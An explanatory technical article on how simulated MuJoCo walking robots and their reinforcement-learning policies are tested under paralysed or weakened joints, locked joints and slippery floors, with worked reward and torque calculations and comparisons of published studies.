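# How reinforcement-learning policies in MuJoCo are tested under paralysed joints and slippery conditions

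## Simulated walkers and the policies that control them

MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact, is a physics engine, a program that computes how jointed bodies move under gravity, motor torque and contact with the ground. Researchers use it to train simulated robots to walk, hop and run through reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Training produces a policy, a function (usually a neural network) that maps what the robot senses to motor commands. A robot that runs well with working motors on an ordinary floor may fall as soon as a joint goes limp or the floor turns slippery. Researchers test how much performance a policy loses under faults like these and how much of that loss further training can recover. Simulation suits these tests because an experimenter can weaken one joint by an exact amount and repeat the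 run many times without damaging a robot.

Many of these tests use robots from Gymnasium, an open-source library that the Farama Foundation maintains. Each robot is part of an "environment", which defines its body, the observations the policy receives, the commands it outputs, the reward formula and the rule for when an attempt ends. Gymnasium has eleven MuJoCo environments, from a pendulum to a humanoid. Experiments with joint faults often use Ant and HalfCheetah.

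### What MuJoCo computes at each step

A MuJoCo model consists of rigid body parts, the joints between them, and actuators, the simulated motors that each turn one number of the action into torque at one joint. Two lists of numbers describe the pose and motion of the body at any moment, the joint positions *q* and the joint velocities *v*. MuJoCo's *Computation*, the chapter of the engine's manual that covers the mathematics, gives the equation of motion as

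*M v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀf*

The unknown is the acceleration *v̇*. *M* is the body's inertia expressed in joint coordinates, and *c* combines gravity with the Coriolis and centrifugal forces that arise when parts rotate. The applied forces *τ* come from the motors and from any springs and dampers in the joints. The constraint forces *f* are mainly those between the feet and the floor, and *Jᵀ* converts them into their effect on each joint.

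The engine first works out from *q* where every body part is and which parts touch. It then computes *M* and *c*, adds up *τ*, and solves for *f*. The last step is the hard part, because the force under a foot and the body's acceleration depend on each other. Many physics engines treat contacts as perfectly hard, so that two surfaces cannot push on each other while they separate. With friction included, that rule leads to problems that take very long to solve exactly in the worst case. MuJoCo drops the rule and lets bodies sink into each other slightly. This makes finding *f* a convex optimisation problem, with a single best answer that standard methods find quickly.

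Because contact in MuJoCo is soft, a foot cannot begin to slide without also moving slightly perpendicular to the floor. The manual describes this effect as numerically small and realistic for soft materials. How hard a foot presses down still limits its sideways grip, and experiments with slippery floors change that limit.

Once the engine has the acceleration, it advances time by a small interval *h*. The semi-implicit Euler method, a standard choice in physics simulation, first updates the velocity, *v*(*t*+*h*) = *v*(*t*) + *h v̇*(*t*), and then uses the new velocity to update the position, *q*(*t*+*h*) = *q*(*t*) + *h v*(*t*+*h*). MuJoCo also offers more elaborate methods that stay stable at larger steps or conserve energy better.

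Each physics step lasts 0.01 simulated seconds by default for Ant and HalfCheetah. Gymnasium holds each command for five physics steps, so the policy issues a new one every 0.05 simulated seconds. An attempt of 1,000 commands, the default limit for both robots, therefore lasts 50 simulated seconds.

### The bodies

The Ant is a four-legged robot that moves in three dimensions. Farama Foundation's *Ant* describes a torso and four two-part legs joined by eight motorised hinges, with one where each leg meets the torso and one in the middle of each leg. The robot stands 75 centimetres tall and weighs about 911 grams, of which the torso makes up 327. John Schulman and colleagues introduced the task in a 2015 paper on estimating how good an action is from noisy experience.

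HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional robot that moves in a vertical plane, so it can pitch forward or backward and land on its back but cannot fall sideways. It has one back leg and one front leg, each with a thigh, a shin and a foot. According to Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, the head and torso form a fixed piece, and motors drive the six remaining joints. The same literature also uses two other planar robots, which *LLM-Explorer* (2025) lists as Hopper, with one leg and three motors, and Walker2d, with two legs and six motors.

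A policy's observations affect how well it can respond to faults. HalfCheetah provides 17 numbers per step: eight positions and angles, and nine velocities. Ant provides 105, of which 13 are positions and angles, 14 are velocities and 78 are external contact forces on its body parts. Neither set includes the robot's horizontal position, the health of its motors or the friction of the floor. A policy with only these observations has to infer a dead motor from movement that doesn't follow its commands, which is hard without a memory of past steps.

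The Ant's joints are numbered differently in its actions and its observations, which can confuse comparisons between experiments. The first action value drives the back right hip, but the first joint angle in the observations belongs to the front left hip. A fault in "joint 0" can therefore refer to either leg, depending on which list the experimenter used. In HalfCheetah, both lists run in the same order, from the back thigh to the front foot.

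### From the policy's output to torque

Gymnasium accepts an action as a list of numbers between −1 and 1, one per motor. In *FlowOpt Policy* (2026), which runs the unmodified Gym version of the HalfCheetah robot, these numbers are normalised commands. The simulation clips them to the allowed range and then multiplies each by the gear of its motor. A HalfCheetah motor can therefore exceed one newton metre, although Gymnasium's documentation labels the action values as torques in newton metres.

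The gear is a constant in the model file. In MuJoCo's general actuator formula, the force is a gain times the command, plus optional terms that depend on the joint's position and speed. A plain motor has a gain of one and no optional terms, so its force equals the command, and the torque is the gear times the command. The rules of *ArtifactArena* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models design robots, give the same formula.

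Actual gear values show how unequal the joints are. The DeepMind Control Suite, a separate collection of MuJoCo tasks, has its own cheetah with the same six motorised joints, and a copy of its model file on Hugging Face contains these gears:

| Joint | Gear | Torque at command 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Back thigh | 120 | 60 N m |
| Back shin | 90 | 45 N m |
| Back foot | 60 | 30 N m |
| Front thigh | 90 | 45 N m |
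| Front shin | 60 | 30 N m |
| Front foot | 30 | 15 N m |

Gymnasium ships a different model file for HalfCheetah, so these values do not automatically carry over to it.

Suppose a policy for DeepMind's cheetah outputs 1.3 for the back thigh and −0.25 for the back shin. Clipping reduces the 1.3 to 1 and leaves the −0.25 unchanged. The gears then scale these values to torques of 120 newton metres at the thigh and −22.5 at the shin. Those torques enter *τ* in the equation of motion, and the engine computes the leg's resulting motion.

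A thigh joint that delivers only 40% of its commanded torque produces at most 48 newton metres instead of 120. The six gear values add up to 450, so a dead back thigh removes more than a quarter of the robot's maximum torque, and a dead front foot removes about a fifteenth. The size of the fault in "one paralysed joint" therefore varies greatly with the joint, even before considering the mechanics of the gait.

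### The rewards

After every action the environment returns a reward, a single number. For the current versions of the two robots, the Farama Foundation's formulas are:

- Ant-v5: reward = healthy bonus + forward reward − control cost − contact cost
- HalfCheetah-v5: reward = forward reward − control cost

The forward reward is speed to the right, calculated as the distance covered during the step divided by 0.05 seconds. The control cost is a weight times the sum of the squared commands. The contact cost is a weight times the sum of the squared contact forces, after Gymnasium clips each force to between −1 and 1.

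| Default setting | Ant-v5 | HalfCheetah-v5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on forward speed | 1 | 1 |
| Weight on control cost | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Weight on contact cost | 0.0005 | no such term |
| Bonus per step while healthy | 1 | no such term |
| Early end of the episode | torso height outside 0.2–1.0 m, or a state value no longer finite | never |
| Step limit | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The Farama Foundation's documentation lists a default bonus of 1 for each step the Ant stays healthy. MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant*, a separate implementation of the same robot, uses the same default. An Ant that stays healthy for a full episode earns 1,000 points from the bonus alone, even if it goes nowhere.

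The "upright bonus", as it is usually called, depends on the torso's height, not its orientation. An Ant on its back still counts as healthy if its torso is between 0.2 and 1.0 metres above the floor. HalfCheetah has no such bonus and its episodes don't end early, so a cheetah that flips over continues upside down until the 1,000 steps run out.

The forward reward is distance divided by time, so its sum over an episode is twenty times the distance covered in metres. A HalfCheetah that averages 5 metres per second travels 250 metres in its 50 seconds and collects 5,000 points before control costs. Its control cost is at most 0.6 points per step, when all six motors run at full effort. The Ant has eight motors and a larger weight on control cost, so its maximum is 4 points per step. This exceeds the forward reward for moving at 3 metres per second, so the formula favours economical gaits. The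 contact cost is small, at most 0.039 points per step.

The control cost also depends on the command and not on the gear, so half power at a strong thigh adds the same penalty as half power at a weak foot.

Scores from different versions of the Ant do not match exactly. Version 4 left out the contact cost by default and, because of a bug, gave the healthy bonus even on steps when the Ant was unhealthy. Version 5 fixed the bug and always includes the contact cost. It also accepts any MuJoCo model file, so users can change the body along with the settings in the table. An example in Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* replaces the Ant with a model of the four-legged robot ANYmal, using a control weight of 0.001 and a healthy range of 0.48 to 0.68 metres.

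### How a policy learns, and how researchers score it

An episode is one attempt, from the starting pose until it ends early or reaches the step limit, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise the expected return. Most algorithms discount later rewards during training, but published scores normally use the undiscounted sum. At a discount factor of 0.99, the default in MushroomRL's Ant, a reward 100 steps ahead (five simulated seconds) counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

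Interpreting a return requires knowing how it was calculated. *FlowOpt Policy* also reports returns for HalfCheetah, but it averages the reward over 100-step episodes and adds penalties for a low torso and for pitching, so its figures are on a different scale from Gymnasium totals.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017, is a standard algorithm for these robots. It usually trains two neural networks. The policy network outputs a bell curve of possible commands for each joint, and the algorithm draws a command from that curve so that the robot tries variations. Because a draw can land outside the allowed range, commands are clipped to it. The value network predicts how much reward will follow from the current state. After a batch of experience, PPO computes an advantage *A* for each action, which estimates how much better or worse the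 result was than the value network predicted. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The "proximal" part keeps each update small. Let *r* be the probability of an action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximises the average of

min( *r A*, clip(*r*, 1−*ε*, 1+*ε*) *A* )

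where *ε* is a small number, often 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% more likely, making it likelier still brings no further gain from that batch, and the same brake applies to bad actions in the other direction. PPO reuses a batch for a few passes, discards it and collects a new one with the updated policy. If a joint fails in the middle of training, the next batches come from the damaged robot, and the updates start to fit the damaged body.

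During training, the network's weights change and the policy's commands are varied randomly. To evaluate the policy, the researcher freezes the weights, usually switches off the random variation, and records the return over multiple episodes. Evaluation can take place after training or at intervals during it to measure progress. A test on an unfamiliar fault may consist of evaluation alone, in which case the policy cannot learn from the fault.

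Training is random in several ways. The network starts with random weights, PPO samples its commands at random, and each episode begins from a slightly different pose. By default, Gymnasium shifts each starting position of both robots by up to 0.1 and adds random starting velocities of similar size. A seed is a number that fixes these random choices, so the same code with the same seed can repeat a run. With identical settings, two seeds can produce gaits of quite different quality, such as a cheetah that gallops steadily and one that slides along on its back. Researchers therefore train each method with several seeds and report the average and spread. Testing a single trained policy over a hundred episodes shows how results vary with the starting pose, but not how they vary between training runs.

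## How joint failures and slippery conditions are defined

Every fault in these tests changes the policy's command to a joint, the torque at the joint, the angles the joint can reach, or the grip of the feet on the floor. In the table below, *a* is the command to one joint, *τ* is the torque a healthy motor would produce from it, and *q* is the joint's angle. A prime marks the value after the fault.

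| Fault | Rule | Physical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Zero torque | *τ*′ = 0 | Dead motor; the joint swings freely |
| Scaled torque | *τ*′ = *k τ*, with *k* between 0 and 1 | Weak motor |
| Clipped command | *a*′ = clip(*a*, −*b*, *b*) | Control signal that saturates early |
| Locked joint | *q* stays between *c* − *δ* and *c* + *δ*, with *δ* small | Jammed joint |
| Reduced range of motion | *q* stays within a fraction *s* of its normal range | Damaged or obstructed joint |
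| Joint friction | A torque of up to *F* opposes any movement | Stiff bearing |
| Floor friction | Sideways force ≤ *μ* × downward force | Icy, ordinary or sticky floor |
| Action slip | With probability *p*, another action replaces *a* | Step with an unintended result |

### Joints that lose torque

The simplest way to disable a joint is to replace its command with zero, which researchers call masking the action. Ant and HalfCheetah take torque commands, so a masked joint receives no torque from its motor and is paralysed. It swings freely except for the effect of any spring or damper in the model.

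Masking works differently on robots whose policies command joint angles. Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *FT-WBC*, studied a four-legged robot that carries an arm. For each of the twelve leg joints, their policy outputs an offset from a default angle. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller, a standard feedback rule, then converts the target angle into torque:

*τ* = *K*p (*q*target − *q*) − *K*d *v*

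Here *v* is the joint's speed, *K*p sets how hard the controller pulls the joint toward its target, and *K*d sets how strongly it damps the movement. A command of zero makes the default angle the target, so the controller holds the joint there and the leg goes stiff. To make the joint limp instead, Zhong and colleagues scale the controller's output, *τ*′ = *k τ*, and set *k* to zero. They used the Isaac Gym simulator, but the formula also applies in MuJoCo.

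The benchmark in *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for its paralysis tests. It reduces the strength of selected joints in steps of 25 percentage points to 0%, then restores it. The policy can still issue full-strength commands, but the joint delivers only the fraction *k*. Severity labels vary between studies. The "partial weakening" that Zhong and colleagues test is *k* = 0.1, a greater loss than any benchmark setting except full paralysis.

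While *k* is above zero, a policy can make up some of the lost torque with larger commands. At *k* = 0.5, for example, raising a command from 0.4 to 0.8 restores the original torque exactly. Commands cannot exceed 1, so the policy can restore the full torque only where the original command was no larger than *k*. A gait that never uses more than a quarter of a joint's torque could in principle continue unchanged at *k* = 0.25, while one that runs the joint at full torque is weakened by the first reduction, to 0.75. The reduction from 0.25 to 0 is the same size, but it removes all control of the joint because no command can then produce torque.

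An experimenter can also weaken a motor by lowering its gear. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, lowered all six gears of DeepMind's cheetah by up to 30%. This removes up to 36 newton metres of torque from the back thigh, whose gear is 120. They stopped at 30% because, in exploratory runs, motors weakened by 40% could not sustain useful movement.

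On a four-legged robot, Agrawal and colleagues instead clipped the commands to a range as narrow as −0.3 to 0.3. Clipping weakens only commands outside the range, whereas a lower gear weakens all of them. In a motor with a gear of 120, a command of 1 produces 84 newton metres when commands are clipped at 0.7, the same as with a 30% lower gear. A command of 0.2 still produces its normal 24 newton metres under clipping, but only 16.8 with the lower gear. A slow walk might therefore be unaffected by clipping but impaired by the lower gear.

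### Joints that stop moving

A joint can also fail by jamming. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Saving the Limping* that a locked joint can still support the body, while a free-swinging one gives way to outside forces. For example, if the floor pushes on a foot with 10 newtons along a line that passes 0.2 metres from the knee, the knee needs 2 newton metres of torque to keep the leg from folding. The motor supplies this torque in a healthy leg and the jam supplies it in a locked one, but a paralysed knee has no source of torque, so it folds.

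A locked joint also hinders walking, since a leg that cannot bend is hard to swing clear of the floor. In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, a limp joint was still worse. Their controller stayed upright in 84.1% of trials with a locked front-left calf joint and in 67.2% with the same joint limp, although it had trained on weakened joints and never on locked ones.

Liu and colleagues, who also used Isaac Gym, lock the joint itself. When the fault begins, their program reads the joint's current angle *c* and overwrites its limits so that it can move only a small tolerance *δ* to either side. It chooses the joint, the moment of failure and *δ* at random. A knee may therefore freeze nearly straight while the foot is on the ground, or bent while the leg swings forward, and the robot has to walk with the knee stuck near that angle.

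Zhong and colleagues instead clip the commanded angle to within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) of a central angle, and the PD controller pulls the joint toward the clipped target. The controller acts like a spring, so a strong enough push can still move the joint out of that range. Liu and colleagues also used this software lock on their physical robot, alongside a 3D-printed mechanism that blocks a calf joint. Clipping commands cannot lock the joints of Ant or HalfCheetah, because their commands are torques. An experimenter has to narrow the joint's limits in the model or add something like a strong spring.

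Reducing the range of motion is a milder version of locking. Agrawal and colleagues shrink each cheetah joint's range around its midpoint. If *m* is the midpoint and *h* is half the width of the normal range, the new limits are

*m* − *s h* and *m* + *s h*

with *s* between 1 and 0.6. The back foot normally moves between −4.01 and 0.87 radians, which gives a midpoint of −1.57 and a half-width of 2.44. At *s* = 0.6 the rule yields limits of about −3.03 and −0.11. The paper prints −2.52 and 0.37 for this case, which is about the right width around a different midpoint, so anyone repeating the test should check the limits in the code.

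Joint friction resists movement with a constant torque, *F*, unlike damping, which grows with speed. A joint at rest stays still until the torque on it exceeds *F*, and once it moves, friction subtracts *F* from the motor's torque. Agrawal and colleagues add up to 25 newton metres of friction to every joint of the cheetah. At that maximum, the front foot, which can produce at most 30 newton metres, has 5 left, a loss of 83%. The back thigh can produce 120 and loses only 21%. The cheetah's legs reverse direction twice per stride, and the friction opposes the motor in both directions.

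Joint friction also resists loads from the body, so a joint with a dead motor and 25 newton metres of friction could carry up to 25 newton metres before folding. A stiff, unpowered joint is therefore between a limp joint and a locked one.

### The meanings of "slippery"

In the 2025 benchmark, "slippery" refers to the friction between the robot's feet and the floor. The friction coefficient *μ* limits how much sideways force a foot can exert before it slides:

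sideways force ≤ *μ* × downward force

If the Ant stands evenly on four feet, each foot presses down with about 2.2 newtons. At *μ* = 0.5, a foot slides once the sideways force exceeds 1.1 newtons. At *μ* = 4, it slides only above 8.9 newtons, about the weight of the whole robot.

Akgül and colleagues use fifteen floor friction values, from 0.5 to 4.0 in steps of 0.25. The name "slippery" is misleading for the twelve values above 1, at which the floor can hold a foot against a sideways force greater than the force pressing it down. Ordinary shoes on dry pavement have less grip than that. The range covers the values at which they found the tasks feasible. Outside it, the robots fell, hardly moved or lost too much reward to control costs.

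The same increase in the friction coefficient *μ* has a larger relative effect on grip when *μ* is low. Moving from 0.5 to 0.75 raises the maximum sideways force by half, while moving from 3.75 to 4.0 raises it by about 7%. A policy that has learned to run at 3.75 would therefore gain little from changing its gait at 4.0.

The benchmark builds on work by Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues, whose Slippery Ant task also changes the friction under the robot. A soft floor is a separate condition. Agrawal and colleagues soften the ground under their four-legged robot to imitate mud or foam, so the feet push off less sharply, but the friction coefficient *μ* stays the same.

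"Slippery" can also mean that the environment sometimes replaces an agent's chosen action with another. Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, built a navigation task of this kind called Slippery Four Rooms, in which an agent moves through simulated rooms using camera images. The probability of replacement drifts over time along a noisy wave. Chua and colleagues compare the effect to walking on wet or icy ground, but the task has no walking robot and does not use MuJoCo. In their MuJoCo experiments, they change the robot's mass.

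Action slip, which replaces the policy's chosen action with another, can happen at any moment, including in mid-air, and no posture prevents it. Low friction matters only while a foot touches the floor, and the robot can reduce sliding by pushing more directly downward. A method that copes with action slip in a navigation task may therefore not help a walker on a low-friction floor.

Another variation adds random noise to the commands. In *Return Augmented Decision Transformer for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) add a random number between −*x* and *x* to the actions of MuJoCo robots and call this "JointNoise". The original command still contributes to the motion, whereas action slip discards it. The noise can also push a joint harder than the policy commanded, which scaled torque never does.

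None of these fault models includes mechanical slip in the actuator, such as backlash in a gearbox. Backlash is a small gap between the gear teeth that the motor must cross before it pushes the joint, and again whenever it changes direction. A plain MuJoCo motor applies its torque directly to the joint, so it has no such gap. To add one, an experimenter would have to give the motor its own rotating part and let that part turn a little before it engages the joint.

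A worn clutch or belt slips differently, transmitting torque up to a limit and sliding above it. Clipping the command roughly reproduces this effect. Scaling the torque fits neither case well, because it reduces gentle and strong pushes by the same proportion.

### When a slippery floor changes nothing

The model file gives a foot and the floor separate friction values, but MuJoCo uses a single value for the contact between them. By default, this appears to be the larger of the two. If so, lowering the floor's friction below the foot's does not reduce the grip any further.

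This could affect the benchmark's lowest friction settings, because Akgül and colleagues changed the floor's friction by editing Gymnasium's model files. If the foot's friction is 0.4, all fifteen floor settings would take effect. If it is 1, the floor settings 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would all give a contact friction of 1, leaving thirteen distinct levels of grip, none below 1. Those three tasks would then be identical, coming first in the version where friction rises and last in the version where it falls. Ant and HalfCheetah have separate model files, so the problem could affect only one of them.

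The effect of a friction edit also depends on where in the model file it is made. MuJoCo's model format has default settings, so an experimenter can change a property once and have the change apply throughout the model. If the feet and the floor both take their friction from the defaults, editing the default changes both, and every setting takes effect. Editing only the floor leaves the feet's friction unchanged. To check whether the settings take effect, an experimenter can pull a resting foot sideways at each one and record the force at which it starts to slide.

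### Where the fault enters the simulation

Two experiments can weaken a joint by the same amount and still produce different rewards, because the control cost depends on the command, not the torque. Multiplying the command by *k* in a wrapper, a layer of code between the policy and the environment, reduces both the torque and the control cost. Lowering the gear in the model file reduces only the torque.

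In this example, a joint at 25% torque capacity receives a command of 0.8 for one step. The joint has a gear of 120, as in the back thigh of DeepMind's cheetah, and the control weight is 0.1, as in HalfCheetah-v5.

| Case | Command received | Gear | Torque | Control cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy joint | 0.8 | 120 | 96 N m | 0.064 |
| Wrapper scales the command | 0.2 | 120 | 24 N m | 0.004 |
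| Model file has a lower gear | 0.8 | 30 | 24 N m | 0.064 |

The robot moves identically in the two faulty cases, but at a quarter of capacity the control cost is sixteen times as high with the lower gear. The ratio is 1/*k*², where *k* is the fraction of capacity remaining, so it is 4 at half capacity and about 1.8 at three-quarters.

If the command stayed at 0.8 in size for a full 1,000-step episode, this joint would reduce HalfCheetah's return by 4 points with the wrapper and 64 with the lower gear. The Ant's control weight is five times as large, so it would lose 20 or 320 points per joint. With two legs (four joints) weakened, the totals would be 80 and 1,280. That gap of 1,200 points would be large, since the Ant's average final returns in the benchmark's paralysis tests lie between about 2,100 and 3,000, although a policy that keeps training would probably learn to send smaller commands.

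Akgül and colleagues state that the policy can output full torques while the applied torque is scaled. This description fits either way of weakening a joint, so it doesn't establish how much control cost a weakened joint incurs. All the methods in the benchmark presumably face the same rule, so comparisons between them should be fair. Comparing the size of the reward drop across studies is riskier, because part of the drop may be control cost for torque that was never applied.

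Where the failure is inserted can also change what a policy learns about a fully paralysed joint. With a wrapper at *k* = 0, the command affects neither the motion nor the reward, so the policy's output for that joint can drift during training. With a gear of zero, any nonzero command still reduces the reward, so training pushes the output toward zero. When the joint recovers, the first policy may start with an arbitrary command and the second with one near zero.

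Lowering the gear affects the reward differently under other formulas. Agrawal and colleagues test DeepMind's cheetah with rewards that depend on speed up to a target, so lowering the gear adds no hidden penalty. Zhong and colleagues penalise the torque applied to each joint, so the penalty should fall along with the torque.

### How much each joint matters

The benchmark's variants differ widely in how much of the robot they disable. The next table shows the loss when the affected joints reach 0% torque capacity. The last column uses the gears of DeepMind's cheetah, so it is only a guide to the benchmark's HalfCheetah.

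| Robot and variant | Disabled joints | Share of motors | Share of total gear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, one leg | 2 | 25% | – |
| Ant, two legs | 4 | 50% | – |
| HalfCheetah, "front-one" | Front foot | 17% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah, "back-one" | Back foot | 17% | 13% |
| HalfCheetah, "cross-v1" | Back foot, front shin | 33% | 27% |
| HalfCheetah, "cross-v2" | Back shin, front foot | 33% | 27% |
| Back thigh alone, for comparison | Back thigh | 17% | 27% |

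Akgül and colleagues disable at most one joint per leg to stop the HalfCheetah robot from resorting to crawling. A HalfCheetah with a disabled front foot can still move its front thigh and shin, so "paralysing a leg" would be the wrong name for this damage. The benchmark never disables a thigh, although losing the back thigh alone would remove as much torque as either of the two-joint variants. Akgül and colleagues describe the robot as having four joints, but it has six motors.

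For the Ant, paralysing a leg means disabling both of its motors. With one limp leg, the robot can still stand motionless on the other three, which form a triangle under its body. With two limp legs, it must keep its balance by moving or let other parts of its body touch the floor. The two-leg variants paralyse both front legs, both back legs, the two left legs, or a diagonal pair. Each disables half the motors, but the working legs are in different positions. Akgül and colleagues skip mirror images, such as the two right legs, because the task would be equivalent.

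The joint numbers follow the order of the Ant's actions, not its observations. For example, the variant that paralyses both back legs includes joint 0, which is a back hip only in the action order.

Torque share is only a rough measure of severity, because a weak joint can be in a critical place. The robot Zhong and colleagues tested fell more often with a limp calf joint than with a limp hip joint. They also use "failure" for faults of different sizes. In training, a fault typically weakened all three joints of one leg, while in the simulated tests it affected one joint at a time.

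## Tests of fixed policies on faults they never met

The simplest test of robustness is to train a policy on a healthy robot, freeze its weights and measure its return under a fault it did not see in training. Any performance that remains comes from what the policy learned on the healthy robot. In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) use "robustness" to mean performance that lasts without further training, and distinguish it from resilience.

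A policy's return under a fault means little without its return on the undamaged robot. Dividing the faulty return by the undamaged one gives the share of performance that remains, though the reward formula can distort it. Suppose an Ant scores 5,000 points when undamaged, and a dead joint leaves it standing still for the whole episode. It still collects the 1,000-point healthy bonus, so it appears to keep 20% of its performance. The same failure would take HalfCheetah's return to about zero, because its reward has no such bonus.

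A high return under the fault shows that the policy is robust to it without having been trained on it. The gait may not have needed the lost torque, or the policy's reactions to ordinary stumbles may also correct for the fault.

A low return is harder to interpret because it could mean that no policy can do the task with that fault, or only that this policy needs more training. Training a new policy from scratch on the damaged robot can help. If the new policy walks, the task is possible with that fault, but if it fails, the task may still be possible, since training can fail for other reasons. Running several frozen policies on the same damaged robot takes less compute, and one success proves that the task is still possible.

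### Behaviour foundation models on weakened robots

In 2026, Agrawal and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind, with faults that appeared only at evaluation. They used behaviour foundation models, which are networks that learn a family of policies from exploratory data without any reward. A list of 50 numbers, *z*, selects one policy from the family. For running, the researchers searched for the *z* whose policy best imitated four recorded expert runs. The network's weights stayed fixed during the search, and all the data came from a robot without faults.

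The standard method, FB-IL, picks the *z* with the lowest average imitation error. Agrawal and colleagues' first alternative, RBFM-Light, assumes that changed physics will make the robot visit some states more often than the expert did. It solves

min over *z* of max over *ρ* of E[ ‖π*z*(*s*) − *a*‖² ], with *D*(*ρ*, *ρ*₀) ≤ *ε*

Here *a* is the expert's action in state *s*, and *ρ*₀ is the distribution of states in the expert runs. An imaginary adversary replaces *ρ*₀ with the worst distribution *ρ* within the allowed distance. The distance *D* is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

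For example, five equally common states with imitation errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0 have an average error of 0.3. At *ε* = 0.2, the adversary can move the weight of one easy state onto the hardest one, which raises the average to 0.48. At *ε* = 0.8, the value used in the experiments, it can move all the weight there, which raises the average to 1.0 and makes the search concentrate on the states where imitation is worst.

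A second version, RBFM-Heavy, allows only distributions that the expert's behaviour could produce under some altered physics, which rules out impossible situations.

On DeepMind's cheetah, the team tested walking and running in both directions with weaker motors, added joint friction or a reduced range of motion. They trained with five seeds and evaluated each for 100 episodes. RBFM-Heavy kept the highest returns, RBFM-Light came second and FB-IL's returns fell fastest. With moderate joint friction, FB-IL's return dropped almost to zero while RBFM-Heavy still moved well, so the cheetah could still do the task and FB-IL had selected an unsuitable policy. All three methods shared one pretrained network, which could already produce a better policy from what it had learned on healthy data.

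On the four-legged robot, all three methods failed once the limit on commands became tight enough, so the comparison is less informative there. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the failure to the task becoming infeasible, but training a policy on the damaged robot would be a stronger test of that explanation.

The cheetah results cover general wear rather than paralysis, since no motor lost more than 30% of its strength. The researchers chose *ε* = 0.8 after comparing five values on a jumping task with a softened floor, which was one of the study's perturbations. Smaller values gave higher returns on the normal floor, but those returns dropped more sharply on the soft one. The researchers did not use the cheetah faults to choose *ε*, so those faults are a fairer test of the chosen value than the soft floor is.

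The robust methods RBFM-Light and RBFM-Heavy needed little extra computing time. They took five and ten minutes respectively to find *z*, compared with one minute for FB-IL and more than five hours for two older robust methods that learn each task separately.

### Training against an adversary

Earlier work tried to prepare policies for trouble without specifying a fault. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, trained a policy alongside an adversary, a second network that tries to minimise the return. Let *b* be the policy's command, *b̄* the adversary's, and *α* a number between 0 and 1 that sets the adversary's power. They defined two versions of the executed action *a*:

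- Probabilistic: *a* = *b* with probability 1 − *α*, and *a* = *b̄* with probability *α*
- Noisy: *a* = (1 − *α*) *b* + *α b̄*

In both versions, the policy is trained to maximise its return against the worst-case adversary. Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic version, which is an adversarial form of action slip, to a sudden push, and the noisy version to an error in the robot's assumed mass.

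Neither version reproduces a permanently dead joint at *α* = 0.1, the value chosen for both. In the probabilistic version, the adversary's interventions last 1.1 steps on average, and the chance that it controls every step in a given run of 20, one simulated second for the Ant, is 10⁻²⁰. When it does intervene, it replaces the commands to every joint, whereas a dead joint leaves the others under the policy's control.

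In the noisy version the adversary acts at every step, but weakly. To cancel a command *b*, it needs *b̄* = −(1 − *α*) *b* / *α*. Since *b̄* must lie between −1 and 1, it can cancel only commands no larger than *α*/(1 − *α*), which is about 0.11 at *α* = 0.1. It can reduce a command of 0.8 only to 0.62. At *α* = 0.5 it could cancel even a full command, but it could do this at every joint at once, and the policy would then be unable to learn anything.

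Robustness to these adversaries might still carry over to a dead joint, but Tessler and colleagues did not test that in their main experiments. They changed the robots' mass and replaced some actions with random ones. In most of their MuJoCo tasks, both versions of their method beat the ordinary training algorithm, DDPG, even without disturbance. The probabilistic version did worse than DDPG at balancing an inverted pendulum, perhaps because the adversary was too strong for the task. They acknowledge that the method does not cover every worst case.

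### Disturbances added to the motor's force

Three years later, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues trained policies without disturbances and added disturbances afterwards (*Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, 2022). Their main task was cart-pole, in which a cart slides back and forth to keep a pole upright. They compared PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC) and two methods that train against adversaries, RARL and RAP. The disturbances were steady pushes, brief impulses, random noise and two repeating waves. They applied each one to the motor's force, the sensor readings or the top of the pole.

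The policies generally coped better with disturbances to actions than with disturbances to observations or dynamics. PPO kept a nearly perfect score while a steady extra force of up to 5 newtons acted on the cart. Brief impulses were one exception, since they caused abrupt failures when applied to actions but had little effect when applied to observations. The ranking also depends on the sizes chosen for each disturbance, because there is no natural way to equate a force on the cart with an error in the pole's angle.

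This result does not imply that a walker can tolerate a dead motor. A working motor can cancel a steady 5-newton push by applying an equal force in the opposite direction, but if a cart-pole's only motor died, the policy would have no means of control. A walker could still use its other joints, so its chances depend on which joint fails and what the remaining ones can do.

### Whether variety in training protects a policy

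A common argument holds that policies become more robust if they experience more variety in training. SAC provides variety by rewarding randomness. It maximises the sum of

*r* + *β H*(π(·|*s*))

where *r* is the reward, *H* is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's commands are, and *β* sets how much that spread is worth. A policy that varies its own commands sees more of the situations that follow a mistake and can learn to recover from them. Zouitine and colleagues cite SAC as an algorithm that this entropy term makes robust.

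The cart-pole tests give this argument little support. SAC had no consistent advantage over PPO, which in its usual form relies much less on entropy. Under steady pushes through the motor, SAC scored slightly higher at first but failed sooner as the force increased. RARL and RAP, which learn against adversaries, performed about as well as PPO overall.

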